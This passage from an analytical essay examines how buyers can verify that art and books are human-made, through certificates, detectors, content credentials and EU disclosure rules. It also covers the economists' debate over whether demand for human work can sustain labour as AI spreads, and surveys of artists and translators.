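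The argument holds only if buyers can't tell AI works from human ones and value AI works less when they know AI made them. As evidence that buyers value them less, De Cooman cites an early labelling experiment and five auctions. The *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which the French collective Obvious made with AI, sold for $432,000 in 2018, 43 times its high estimate. Of the four later works, one beat its high estimate, one matched it, one sold within its estimated range and one didn't sell. De Cooman concedes that five auctions can't establish a trend.

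He also expects AI pictures to be worth less because copyright may not protect them. That matters to a company that wants exclusive use of a cartoon character, but much less to a collector, who doesn't usually get the copyright when she buys a painting.

The paper says in one place that the art market is unlikely to collapse, but concludes that human artists will leave it. Each claim could be true of a different part of the market. A gallery that has known its painters for years can keep nearly all its labels true. In an anonymous online shop where anyone can upload a hundred prints a day, the share of true labels could easily fall below half. De Cooman (2023) also points out in *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* that proof of origin does nothing for buyers who don't care about origin.

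### When a claim is worth believing

Buyers can rely on a claim when lying costs more than it earns. McGurk and Khachaturov write this condition as

c_A > π > c_H

where π is the premium for a believable claim, c_H is what it costs a human maker to prove her claim, and c_A is what it costs an AI seller to fake one. In the painting example, the premium is $60. If proof costs a painter $5 and faking it costs an AI seller $80, only painters will have it. If faking costs $20, AI sellers will have it too, and it tells buyers nothing.

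McGurk and Khachaturov expect the premium for human-made work to grow as AI output spreads, while better imitation makes faking easier. Both changes make lying more attractive, so a proof that works now could fail later. They also argue that the condition partly enforces itself, because an AI work with a human label contradicts that label. This is a weak safeguard, because buyers can't see the contradiction.

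A seller who lies about who made a picture is also less likely to be caught than one who lies about the quality of a car. A bad car breaks down, so a warranty on it costs the seller more than a warranty on a good one. But a buyer never learns who made a picture from having it on the wall, and De Cooman concludes that warranties don't work as a signal of human origin.

### Promises and certificates

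A maker can say a work is her own as easily when it is false as when it is true. The claim's weight as evidence depends on what she would lose if she were caught lying, which is a lot for a novelist with a long career and very little for a seller who can open a new account tomorrow. In 2023 the photographer Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated picture, then revealed how he had made it and declined the prize.

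An author's word may not protect her from suspicion either. *Should we label books as written by humans?* (Waring, 2026) reports that the publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* from future publication over concerns that she had used AI. Ballard denied using it herself, but a denial can't settle such a dispute because a dishonest author can make one as easily as an honest author.

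Publishers in Austria rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), an article from a company that sells AI tools to writers. The contract makes lying riskier, because an author who hides her use of AI breaks it, but the cover still doesn't show readers whether AI was used.

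Certificates from authors' organisations add a public logo and a signed agreement to the author's word. In the United States, the Authors Guild opened its "Human Authored" scheme to members in January 2025 and, in March 2026, to anyone with a book published in the country. The author attests that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI text, and each title gets its own number. According to the Authors Guild, members pay nothing, while others pay $10 a title and must prove their identity. The fee doesn't deter false claims, because honest authors pay it too. The identity check does more to deter them, since it links each claim to a real name.

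Britain's Society of Authors launched its own scheme in March 2026. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books after six months. The scheme relies entirely on an honour code, according to The Blog Herald's *The Society of Authors just launched a label* (2026).

The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November. One of the scheme's organisers writes in the newsletter *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026) that an early question was how the union would verify honest use, and complains that critics focus on absolute proof. An honour code may well be good enough while the premium is small, because few authors have much reason to cheat, but more would cheat if the logo began to sell a lot of books.

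### Detectors and file histories

AI detectors look for statistical traces of AI in a finished text or picture. They are cheap and work without the maker's help, but their mistakes can seriously harm people. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 90 AI manuscripts and 45 human ones, so a third of the accused authors wrote their own work. Such errors matter less in a study of thousands of novels than in a decision about one author. The Canadian newsletter describes a "gotcha" trend in which people run prize-winning writing through detectors and publicly accuse the writer.

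Only 10 of the 865 cleared manuscripts in this example are by AI, so a clean result looks more reliable, but a cheat can revise her text until it passes the same detector. McGurk and Khachaturov describe reliable detection of AI text as technically contested. They say the same of watermarks, hidden signals that an AI company builds into its output. De Cooman thinks average users probably can't remove a watermark. People who sell fakes for a living have more reason to learn how. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person made the work, because the software may never have added one.

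Content credentials record a file's history as someone makes it. A camera or drawing program that supports C2PA, the standard for these credentials, records how the file began, what edits followed and whether they used AI. It then digitally signs the record, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. This takes little effort if the software supports it, but it can reveal more than a maker wants to share, such as the fact that an illustrator spent forty minutes on a $500 drawing.

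The record can be accurate and still mislead. Someone who photographs an AI picture on a screen gets a signed record of a real photograph, and someone who types out a chatbot's story gets a record of real typing. McGurk and Khachaturov argue more generally that a file's history doesn't establish how much a person's judgement mattered to the result.

### Films and live performance

A painter can film herself at work and attach a time-lapse video to the sale. De Cooman considers this an efficient signal and compares it to a dispute over a gold tiara that the Louvre bought in 1896 as an antique. When the goldsmith Israel Rouchomowsky said he had made it, the museum's expert didn't believe him. Rouchomowsky produced photographs from his studio and recreated small details of the tiara without looking at it.

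Filming an artist at work takes little money but some time, and not every artist wants to be watched. De Cooman notes that filming is useless for novelists because a film of someone typing doesn't show where the words came from. A painter on film could also be copying an AI picture, as the British painters did openly when they turned Keke's image into a canvas. AI can generate videos too, so the film itself may need proof that it is real.

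*Struggle Premium*, the survey in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human work, also asked what makes effort most visible. Respondents chose videos of the process most often (23.1%), followed by time spent (15.6%) and written explanations (15.0%). These appear to be shares of all the answers selected, since 23.1% of the 70 respondents isn't a whole number of people. The paper describes the respondents as university students, but its table lists only 50 students.

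The question about paying more compared a human work with visible effort to an AI work with no visible process, so people who chose the human work may have wanted a human maker, evidence of effort, or both. Respondents clearly preferred the human work, averaging 1.73 on a scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI", but the paper oddly describes this as a low inclination to distinguish between the two.

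The survey also reports that signs of effort moderately improved ratings of AI work. If so, films of the process could also help people who sell AI work, because someone who spent thirty hours refining prompts can film that. But the paper gives no figures for the improvement, and its published questionnaire contains no question that measures it. To test the effect of films, an experiment would need to show people the same AI picture with and without a film of the process.

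Live performance is the hardest proof to fake, since the audience watches a person do the work. It is also expensive, because the performer has to be there every time, whereas one film of an artist at work can persuade thousands of buyers. Even a concert is limited as proof, since AI may have written the music and singers can mime to a recording.

### Work that is partly human

McGurk and Khachaturov expect most work to combine human and AI contributions, so a plain "human" or "AI" label will often mislead. The Authors Guild has already had trouble drawing the line. It removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from its definition of permitted AI use because a detailed AI outline could replace much of the author's creativity, according to its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, but another page on its website lists brainstorming and research as acceptable. The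 Canadian scheme allows AI for research and outlining, according to Entangled Text, so the same two-word label can mean different things on American and Canadian books.

De Cooman borrows a solution from customs law. When a product is made in several countries, the European Union treats it as coming from the one where it last underwent substantial processing. By analogy, a work would count as human-made only if the person's contribution was substantial compared with the machine's, so choosing the best of several generated pictures wouldn't be enough.

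He suggests measuring a person's contribution by the value it adds. That becomes circular if value means price, because the label the test is supposed to assign also affects the price. Suppose an illustrator reworks an AI draft worth $40. If the finished picture sells for $100 with a human label, she has added $60, more than half its value, and qualifies for the label. If it sells for $50 with an AI label, she has added only $10 and doesn't qualify.

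McGurk and Khachaturov's test, "constitutive human presence", is whether a person's judgement, attention, authorship, responsibility or participation is essential to what the buyer is paying for or incidental to it. A wedding photographer who uses AI to remove noise from her pictures passes easily, because the couple are paying for her judgement and presence. An illustrator who draws every line of a personal comic but lets AI invent the characters probably fails.

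This fits the way people buy things better than a percentage would, but it depends on the buyer's reasons, which vary. One reader of a translated crime novel pays for the author's plot and another for the translator's prose, and a publisher can't print a different label for each. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want records of who did what, including who made the final decisions, who is liable for mistakes and which stages used AI. Buyers could then apply their own standards, if willing to read the record. But buyers in Mandel and Imas's auction bid much less for work with even minimal AI involvement, which gives makers a reason to leave small uses out of the record.

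### Verification as protection for workers

McGurk and Khachaturov argue that verification should count as "labor infrastructure" because it determines which workers can earn a premium for being human. Most discussions of labels focus instead on buyers who might be deceived. A sales platform that controls the verification badge can charge workers for it or rank badge holders higher in search results. An illustrator who leaves the platform may also lose the reputation she built there.

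They therefore want workers to be able to take their proof from one platform to another and to help run the systems that certify them. They also want independent audits of any software that scores how human a person's work seems, because such scores can be discriminatory, lead to false accusations and reward people who manipulate them. Certificates from authors' organisations already come close to some of these aims, since authors' representatives run them and the logo stays with the book wherever it is sold.

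It is uncertain how much this would help workers. McGurk and Khachaturov call their own claim about bargaining power "normative and under-tested". They cite Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated submissions, as early evidence of a separate market for human art, but concede that it doesn't show a lasting price premium.

Stronger proof generally requires more surveillance. Recording an illustrator's screen all day would make cheating harder, but it would also let a client or employer watch every pause. McGurk and Khachaturov propose collecting only the minimum record needed to support a claim and banning the monitoring of workers' emotions. However, a certifier that collects less has to trust the maker more.

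Random inspections are one compromise. Suppose a human label adds $2 to an author's profit on each of 3,000 copies, so a false label earns her $6,000. If exposure would cost her $50,000 in future income, and an inspection of her drafts catches half of all liars, then inspecting one certified book in four deters her by raising her expected loss to $6,250. A beginner with only $5,000 to lose could still expect to profit from lying even if the certifier inspected every book. Inspections therefore work best for authors with established careers, whom readers already have the most reason to trust.

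Verification can also exclude honest makers. McGurk and Khachaturov warn that migrant workers, people in poorer countries and those in informal jobs may be least able to afford certification, even when their work depends heavily on human effort. A $10 fee is trivial for a bestselling author but takes a fifth of the income from a book that earns $50. So far, the British scheme is open only to the society's members and doesn't cover illustrated works. If buyers come to treat a missing certificate as a sign of AI, people outside these schemes could be worse off than before the schemes existed.

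### Disclosure rules in force in late 2026

The most extensive rules in force in Europe come from the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. AI companies must put hidden, machine-readable marks in their output and provide a way to detect them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Professional users, but not private ones, must visibly label deepfakes, which the law defines broadly as realistic pictures, sound or video that could pass as authentic. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

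The law is mainly meant to prevent deception about real people and events, so it leaves large gaps for buyers of art. The table shows how the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July apply to some typical creative work.

| Work | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| AI cartoon of an invented scene | Yes | No |
| AI picture that passes for a photograph of a real event | Yes | Yes |
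| AI song in the style of an existing artist | Yes | Yes, but in a way that doesn't spoil enjoyment |
| Novel written by AI | Yes | Generally no |
| AI translation of a human novel | No | Generally no |

Novels mostly don't need visible labels because the rule for text covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest. Such publications are also exempt if someone has reviewed their substance or exercised editorial control, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing them. Translations need no hidden mark because the Commission treats them as a minor alteration of existing text. A publisher can therefore switch from human to AI translators without telling readers, at least under this article.

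Work that mixes human and AI material counts as synthetic for hidden marks unless the AI did only minor editing. The marks show how a work was made, not who made it, and AI companies don't have to keep a full history of each file. The Commission only encourages online platforms to preserve the marks.

YouTube has begun to label AI videos automatically, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). Steam requires game developers to disclose their use of AI, and Deezer detects AI tracks itself and lets listeners filter them out. Compulsory labels work best when people earn nothing extra by lying and face a real penalty for it, as in the stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied.

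Nearly all these rules are for identifying AI work. None certifies human work, so an illustrator who sells a hand-drawn lighthouse in a Paris shop still has to supply her own proof that she made it. The shop can sell a print of an AI-generated cartoon lighthouse beside hers without a visible label, and a mark in the file's metadata is lost when the picture is printed.

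## Whether demand for human-made goods can sustain human labour

Reliable labels would help buyers find human-made work, but they can't create enough buyers to support everyone who loses other work to AI. Whether demand could be large enough is partly a question about the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than for owning machines, land or companies. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says it is about 60%, and has been roughly that for centuries. His guests disagree about what will happen to it once machines can do nearly everything people can. Alex Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, thinks human work will remain a substantial part of the economy. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research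 group Epoch AI, thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero.

### From cheaper goods to more human work

Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* starts with the example of Starbucks. Machines can easily make coffee, and the company spent years automating its cafés, but it then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said customers stayed longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. This is weak evidence of demand for human labour, because the company changed several things at once and some of them, such as the seats, don't involve human labour.

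In the general argument, automation makes goods cheaper, so people can buy what they bought before and have money left over. As their real incomes rise, they spend a larger share of their money on things they value partly because a person provides them. Spending and jobs therefore move into what Imas calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and craft.

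His precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into manufacturing and then services.

Suppose a worker needs an hour to make a shirt or give a haircut, and each costs $20. A customer with $40 buys one of each. New machines then let a worker make four shirts an hour, so a shirt costs $5. A haircut still takes an hour and still costs $20, because hairdressers who earned less than shirtmakers would change jobs. If the customer still buys one of each, the haircut rises from half of her spending to 80%. Work that machines can't speed up becomes more expensive compared with everything else, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Imas sees it as an advantage here, since the work that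 becomes relatively expensive is the work that still employs people.

The customer also has $15 left over, and the effect on jobs depends on how she spends it. If she buys three more shirts, the haircut falls back to half of her spending. If she buys a short massage, human services rise to $35 of her $40. Economists describe such choices with the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand for something rises when income rises by 1%. At unchanged prices, a good or service takes a growing share of people's budgets as they get richer if its elasticity is above 1, and a shrinking share if it is below 1.

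Imas's case depends on demand for relational goods rising strongly with income. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also argues that the desire to have what others can't, which he measured in bidding experiments, is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with other people. He therefore expects people to tire of relational goods more slowly than of food.

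Imas says labour's share of income may well fall. That wouldn't necessarily make workers poorer. If it fell from 60% to 20% while the economy grew sixfold, total pay would double, although income from capital would rise twelvefold. Land, energy and computing power could also absorb a lot of the new wealth. Imas thinks the argument works best for rich countries. Poorer countries that export goods could lose their customers if automated factories in rich countries start to make the same goods.

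The second step also assumes that most people share in the higher incomes. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), an article from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, describes an "extreme" scenario by the AI company Anthropic in which the economy grows by 15.4% a year while unemployment reaches 12% overall and 18% among "cognitive" workers. However cheap shirts become, people who lose their wages can't hire a music teacher unless they have another source of income.

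### What earlier shifts between sectors show

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, studied why workers moved between farming, manufacturing and services in 39 countries after the Second World War. They estimated how demand for each sector's output responds to income and prices, then calculated how much of the predicted movement income and prices could each account for.

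Imas quotes a finding by Comin and colleagues that income effects account for over 75% of these shifts. That figure comes from their 2019 draft. Their 2020 revision lowered it to over 73%, and the published abstract uses only the phrase "the bulk". In the revision, income effects account for 98% of the predicted shift between farming and manufacturing. For the shift between manufacturing and services, income alone accounts for 84% and prices alone for 27%. These add up to more than 100% because incomes and relative prices moved together, and attributing the whole overlap to prices leaves 73% for income. The economist Timo Boppart, who used American data and a different model, had found that income and prices mattered about equally.

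The third step of Imas's argument is therefore well supported for services as a whole. But services include phone contracts and bank accounts, and few people care whether a person provides those. The study doesn't test whether richer people want more human involvement.

Even for services, spending outpaces income by less as countries get richer. Comin and colleagues put the income elasticity for services at 1.29 in Tanzania in 2000 but only 1.04 in the Netherlands. It has to approach 1 as services come to make up nearly all spending, because total spending can't keep growing faster than income. The relational sector is smaller than services as a whole, so its elasticity could stay high for longer, but Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to measure such things.

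*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) examines how much labour goes into the things households buy. Richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, so economic growth alone should raise labour's share of income. But that share was fairly stable until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer explains this by arguing that equipment became cheaper and companies used it in place of workers. Labour's share fell most in the production of goods that rely heavily on equipment.

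Imas and Trammell both cite this result. Imas takes it to mean that demand can move towards human work even while the total labour share falls. Trammell points out that the shift in demand was too weak to stop the fall. (Imas told Patel that changes in accounting may explain some or even all of the apparent decline.)

### A model in which nearly all spending goes to people

Trammell made his case in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), shortly before Imas's essay appeared. In standard economic models, the labour share falls towards zero once machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them. Trammell first argues that these models could be wrong because some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning they include a person's work by definition. For example, a concert by human musicians requires human musicians, however well robots play.

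He supposes that people's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L is the quantity of human work. No amount of machine goods can provide more than 10 units of satisfaction, and no amount of human work can provide more than 1. People in this model can live very well without human work and want it only mildly.

One more unit of machine goods adds 10e^−K to satisfaction, and one more unit of human work adds e^−L. Prices are proportional to these amounts, because otherwise people could gain by buying less of one thing and more of the other. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives the spending on each, so the labour share is

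L e^−L / (L e^−L + 10K e^−K)

L is measured per person, so it stays at 1 however many machines are added, and spending on human work stays at 0.37.

| Machine goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine goods doubles, but the value of one more unit falls by a factor of about 148. People then have nearly all the machine goods they could want, so those goods sell for almost nothing and nearly all spending goes to human work. Yet human work provides only about 6% of total satisfaction in the last row. A high labour share in this model therefore reflects the scarcity of human work and does not mean that people care about it more than anything else.

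The model also reproduces the spending pattern that Imas points to. At K = 5, a person with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human work. A person with an average budget spends 52% of it on human work, and the very rich spend about five-sixths of theirs.

### Competition for time

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the model leaves out several things, including the listener's time. Someone who spends an evening listening to a human pianist can't spend it on something else, and they give up more as machine entertainment improves.

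He changes the formula to

(1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

where L is now the fraction of people's time they spend on human-intrinsic goods and N is the quality of what machines offer. All the time spent with human performers would be worth 1, and all the time spent on machine entertainment would be worth N(1 − e^−K). If the second figure is 0.9, people spend all their time with human performers. If it rises to 1.1, they spend none, even if every concert is free.

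The switch is this abrupt only because the formula leaves out boredom. Real people would probably still go to a concert occasionally. But they already spend much more on films than on live theatre, and Trammell expects rich passengers to prefer a driverless taxi to a free ride with a human driver. Similar limits apply to things that take little time. A hand-painted picture needs wall space, and a meal cooked by a human uses up an appetite that a better machine-made meal could have satisfied. Trammell thinks such limits could push wages to zero. In simpler models, wages keep rising but their share of income falls.

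### New things to buy

The model also assumes that machines only make more of the same goods. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reason in the same way. They expect Mongolians to produce all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want one day, while a song will always take a singer the same time to perform. They conclude that singers will eventually earn nearly all the country's income. A thousand years later, singers' share is still close to zero, because people have invented cars, smartphones and other goods that no number of horses could replace.

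To allow for inventions, Trammell replaces the limit of 10 on satisfaction from machine goods with a ceiling N that rises as new goods appear. In the units of the earlier table, the formula's term for machine goods becomes N(1 − e^(−10K/N)), which matches the original when N is 10. The next table shows the labour share at K = 10 for different ceilings.

| Most satisfaction that machine goods can provide | Labour share at K = 10 |
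|---|---|
| 10 (no new goods) | 99% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

At K = 1, before any new goods, the labour share was 9%. If the quantity of machine goods then grows tenfold while inventions triple the ceiling, the share is still 9%, but faster invention would lower it. New kinds of human services would help only if people came to value an hour of human work more, because there are no more hours to sell. Trammell also expects intelligent machines to design new goods themselves.

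Trammell finds the same pattern in soft drinks. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now. The company controls how much Coke it sells, which should have helped it keep its share, but rivals invented other drinks. The comparison may understate human workers' prospects, because rivals can imitate a drink's taste but no invention can turn a robot into a person. Trammell concedes that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs, and that this may remain true of sport whatever anyone invents, but he doubts that being human will be enough to sustain demand for workers in most other markets.

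### Other scarce goods, and people who keep investing

Other things besides human work will be scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and clear flight paths for private jets. If one such good is as scarce as human work and people value it equally, the labour share in Trammell's original model at K = 10 drops from 99% to about 50%. With nine such goods, it drops to 10%.

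People may also keep spending on machine-made goods that help them win contests, such as weapons, advertising and legal services. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but either side would risk losing if it cut back. Some people might always want more machine-made goods so they can live longer or give to charity on a vast scale.

Current figures don't suggest that human performance is about to dominate the economy. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, slightly less than mining at 1.2%. Wages in the sector are less than 0.6% of GDP, or about 1% of all pay, even though the category includes gyms and casinos. It does leave out some creative work, such as film production. If spending on the sector had an income elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold rise in incomes would raise its share of GDP to only about 3.5%, assuming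 prices didn't change.

Imas expects competition for status to keep people spending on relational goods. Trammell replies that people can also compete for status by investing, for instance in sports teams, newspapers or space companies, or by trying to become the richest person in the world. People who prefer to compete this way save more, so over time they own more of the wealth and their preferences count for more. Once machines can build machines without human help, two people competing to own the most machines could in principle drive the labour share to zero.

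Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in his company's shares. Imas answered that the great industrialists spent their fortunes on things like libraries and eventually died, and that rich people will consume more if the returns on investment fall. Trammell thinks heirs and foundations broke up those fortunes, which might not happen if the owners lived much longer. Investment still creates work because people are needed to build factories and data centres. In Trammell's scenario it no longer does, so it matters far more whether the rich spend or reinvest their money.

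### How broad the relational sector is

Industrialisation seems an obvious counterexample to Imas's argument, because people became much richer while most artisans disappeared. Imas answers that a factory shirt met the basic need for clothing at a tiny fraction of the old price, and most families were too poor to pay extra for a weaver's work. Once basic goods are cheap enough and incomes high enough, he expects demand for handmade goods to return. But most families in rich countries can now afford an occasional handmade shirt, and nearly all the clothes they buy are still factory-made.

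His other answer is that the relational sector is already large. Teaching, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, roughly three in ten workers. In the interview with Patel, he described a doctor who now spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. The job belongs to the relational sector if AI takes over everything except explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient, and patients will pay more for a human to do that part.

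However, the relational part of a job may need fewer people than the whole job does now. Suppose a doctor sees 10 patients a day and AI frees enough time to see 30. If lower prices double the number of appointments, the country needs a third fewer doctors, even if every patient insists on seeing a human. The number of doctors employed stays the same only if appointments triple. Imas accepts that the result depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices.

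Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that the relevant question for predicting labour's future is his own, about the labour share once new goods appear. Imas had suggested looking at what today's billionaires buy, such as handmade clothes and art by particular people. Trammell objected that the rich have spent more than the poor on such things since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on human performers is still about zero. The spending of a medieval lord with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money in 2026, because the lord couldn't buy most of what the American buys. The same problem applies to today's billionaires, who can't buy the goods of the future.

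This is a strong objection to predicting future spending from what rich people buy today. It is less persuasive when applied to the whole relational sector, since singers are a tiny part of it. But the large number of nurses and teachers doesn't prove Imas right, because until recently no machine could do much of their work. A hospital may employ 500 nurses because patients want human care or because it has no alternative, and we can't tell which from its payroll.

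### Many ordinary jobs or a few well-paid ones

Even a large relational sector could pay most of its workers badly. McGurk and Khachaturov predict a "barbell" distribution of income, with much of the economy's value going to the owners of AI infrastructure at one end and a smaller amount to a narrow group of verified human workers at the other. The barbell does not describe how many people have jobs. They expect ordinary professional work, in the middle, to lose the scarcity that kept its pay up. A translator or commercial illustrator may become more productive with AI and still earn less, because many other people can now produce similar work.

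Three kinds of human work are expected to earn a premium. Therapists and tutors sell their personal attention, potters and painters sell work whose origin matters to buyers, and doctors and lawyers take responsibility for their decisions. But care workers, who are disproportionately women, migrants and people on low incomes, might not receive the extra money clients pay for human care. An agency might keep it, for instance.

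This prediction can be right even if Imas is right about jobs. Tens of millions of people might work in care and hospitality for modest pay while a few famous chefs and musicians earn enormous sums. Trammell similarly argues that if the labour share stays above zero only because of a few top entertainers, typical wages will still shrink compared with the rest of the economy. American telephone operators are a less extreme precedent. Automation eliminated their jobs between 1920 and 1940, and Imas told Patel that they found other work, but at lower pay.

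A Financial Times columnist warned in The Irish Times in May 2026 that large numbers of people could end up competing to please a small elite. If a country had 100 million households and 50 million relational workers, and only the richest 1% of households could afford them, each of those households would have to pay for 50 full-time workers. At 40 hours each, the workers would provide 2,000 hours of attention a week, but a family of four is awake for only about 450 hours a week between them. Some of the workers could make furniture instead, but a house has limited room for it. A relational sector on the scale Imas describes therefore needs customers with ordinary incomes, whether from wages, shares in companies or government payments.

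### Data that would separate the views

Imas and Trammell agree that the outcome is uncertain, and Imas told Patel that economists need a "Manhattan Project for data". He first asks for experiments that compare a fully automated service with one in which a person does a single task. For example, patients might choose between receiving the same diagnosis from an AI and from a doctor, at different prices, and some should actually have to pay. Repeating the experiment for teaching, childcare and restaurant meals would show how much of the relational sector depends on a wish for human contact.

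Researchers could test Trammell's objection by comparing American households that had the same real income in 1990 and 2025, adjusting for changes in prices. If the later households spend a smaller share on human services, new goods have probably drawn money away from those services, even if richer households spend more on them in both years. Time-use surveys could test his other main point by showing whether people who get better machine entertainment spend fewer hours at concerts, lessons and cafés.

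| Question | Answer that would favour Imas | Answer that would favour Trammell |
|---|---|---|
| Will people pay for a person when a machine does the task equally well? | Yes, in many common services | Only in a few, such as sport |
| Do households spend less on human services than equally rich households did in the past? | No | Yes |
| Does better machine entertainment reduce the time people spend on human services? | Little | A lot |
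| What do the richest people do with extra income? | Spend it on human services | Reinvest it in machines |

Testing McGurk and Khachaturov's prediction requires data on how pay is distributed. If average pay in the relational sector rises while median pay stagnates, a few people are earning most of the premium. In a later project with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before employment. Steady job numbers in teaching or nursing would therefore not be enough to show that demand for human work has not fallen.

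## What creators lose and keep besides income

If human work earns a smaller share of income, governments or AI companies could replace some of the lost money. But creative work can give its maker at least three other things: recognition, when people know she made the work and think well of it; the exercise of a skill, when she does something difficult herself; and being needed, when somebody would miss her work and couldn't easily replace it.

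A creator can lose income, the use of her skill, recognition or the people who rely on her without losing the rest. A ghostwriter earns money, uses her skill and has a publisher who relies on her, but readers don't know her name. A translator who switches to editing machine translations may keep her clients while doing very little writing. Income losses in illustration, music and translation are much better documented than losses of the other three kinds.

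### Recognition and suspicion

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. They recruited 343 online, checking portfolios or similar evidence, and the other 35 through a professional convention and artists they trusted. Three-quarters of the respondents made their living mainly from art.

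More artists said generative AI had reduced their opportunities to earn (90%) than said it had reduced their income (54%). 75% said it had made their jobs or client base less secure, and only 17% felt positive about the future of their careers.

Some also described the strain of having to prove that their work is human-made, which can affect even artists who keep every customer. People online now inspect pictures for signs of AI, and one illustrator wrote of the "pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person." Another artist had seen others falsely accused and now records most work in progress.

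Suspicion of AI can also bring recognition to artists who avoid it. One illustrator said that not using AI was part of why many clients chose them, and another, who also makes traditional prints, had gained customers as AI pictures spread. A scientific illustrator said that art directors in serious fields blacklist anyone they catch using AI.

The survey probably overstates how unhappy artists are. Its invitation said it was about AI's effects on the workplace, which would attract people with complaints. It also spread partly through the social network of Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 92% disliked it strongly.

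### Skill, with and without AI

Most of these artists protect their skill by refusing to use AI. Among the respondents, 85% never used it in their work. Their clients and employers were split about evenly between encouraging AI, discouraging it and doing neither. Freelancers more often faced discouragement, while employees more often faced pressure to use it. One animator said the encouragement was so strong "that it feels mandatory."

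Artists who refuse to use AI can still lose part of the job. Some clients send them AI pictures to work from, so they still draw but no longer invent the scene. A third of respondents also said clients or employers now expected work sooner.

Translators who use AI are less gloomy. For *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2026) interviewed 41 translators, 39 of them Chinese, in March and April 2025. Twenty-six reported little change in their professional identity, 10 felt that AI was eroding it, and five thought translators should redefine their profession around skill with AI.

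The translators also described their role before and after they began to use AI. Some now called themselves "word surgeons" or "supervisors". Others, more often beginners, chose "word babysitters" or "brick carriers". Both groups may do similar work, since a supervisor and a babysitter both watch over text that a machine has drafted. Experienced translators may find this work easier to accept because they have already proved they can translate without help.

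Some translators also lost recognition. A client wrongly attributed one video game translator's creative work to AI, and a state-owned company gave its translators secretarial duties. But some academic clients came to value linguists more after seeing the errors AI makes.

Mao and Zheng then surveyed 268 translators who used generative AI. They tested whether the translators' use of AI, opinion of it and skill with it predicted three kinds of harm to professional identity. These factors explained 8.5% of the differences in job dissatisfaction, 4.1% in feeling under-recognised and 1.6% in perceived loss of status. Mao and Zheng write in the abstract that the survey validated the negative impact of relying too much on AI, but these figures suggest that other things matter far more.

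Translators who knew more about AI were somewhat less dissatisfied. Training might help, but people who dislike AI may also avoid learning about it. Dissatisfaction was highest among those who used AI moderately often. Mao and Zheng take this to mean that as translators use AI more often, their work becomes less satisfying at first and more rewarding later. But they surveyed each person only once, so the unhappiest users may have given up before they became heavy users.

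Most respondents to the artists' survey refuse AI, whereas the translators' survey excluded 84 people because they didn't use it. This could explain much of the difference in mood between the two professions.

### Being needed by clients who could use AI themselves

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. They were mostly students who designed logos, built websites or wrote marketing material for clients on platforms such as Upwork. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

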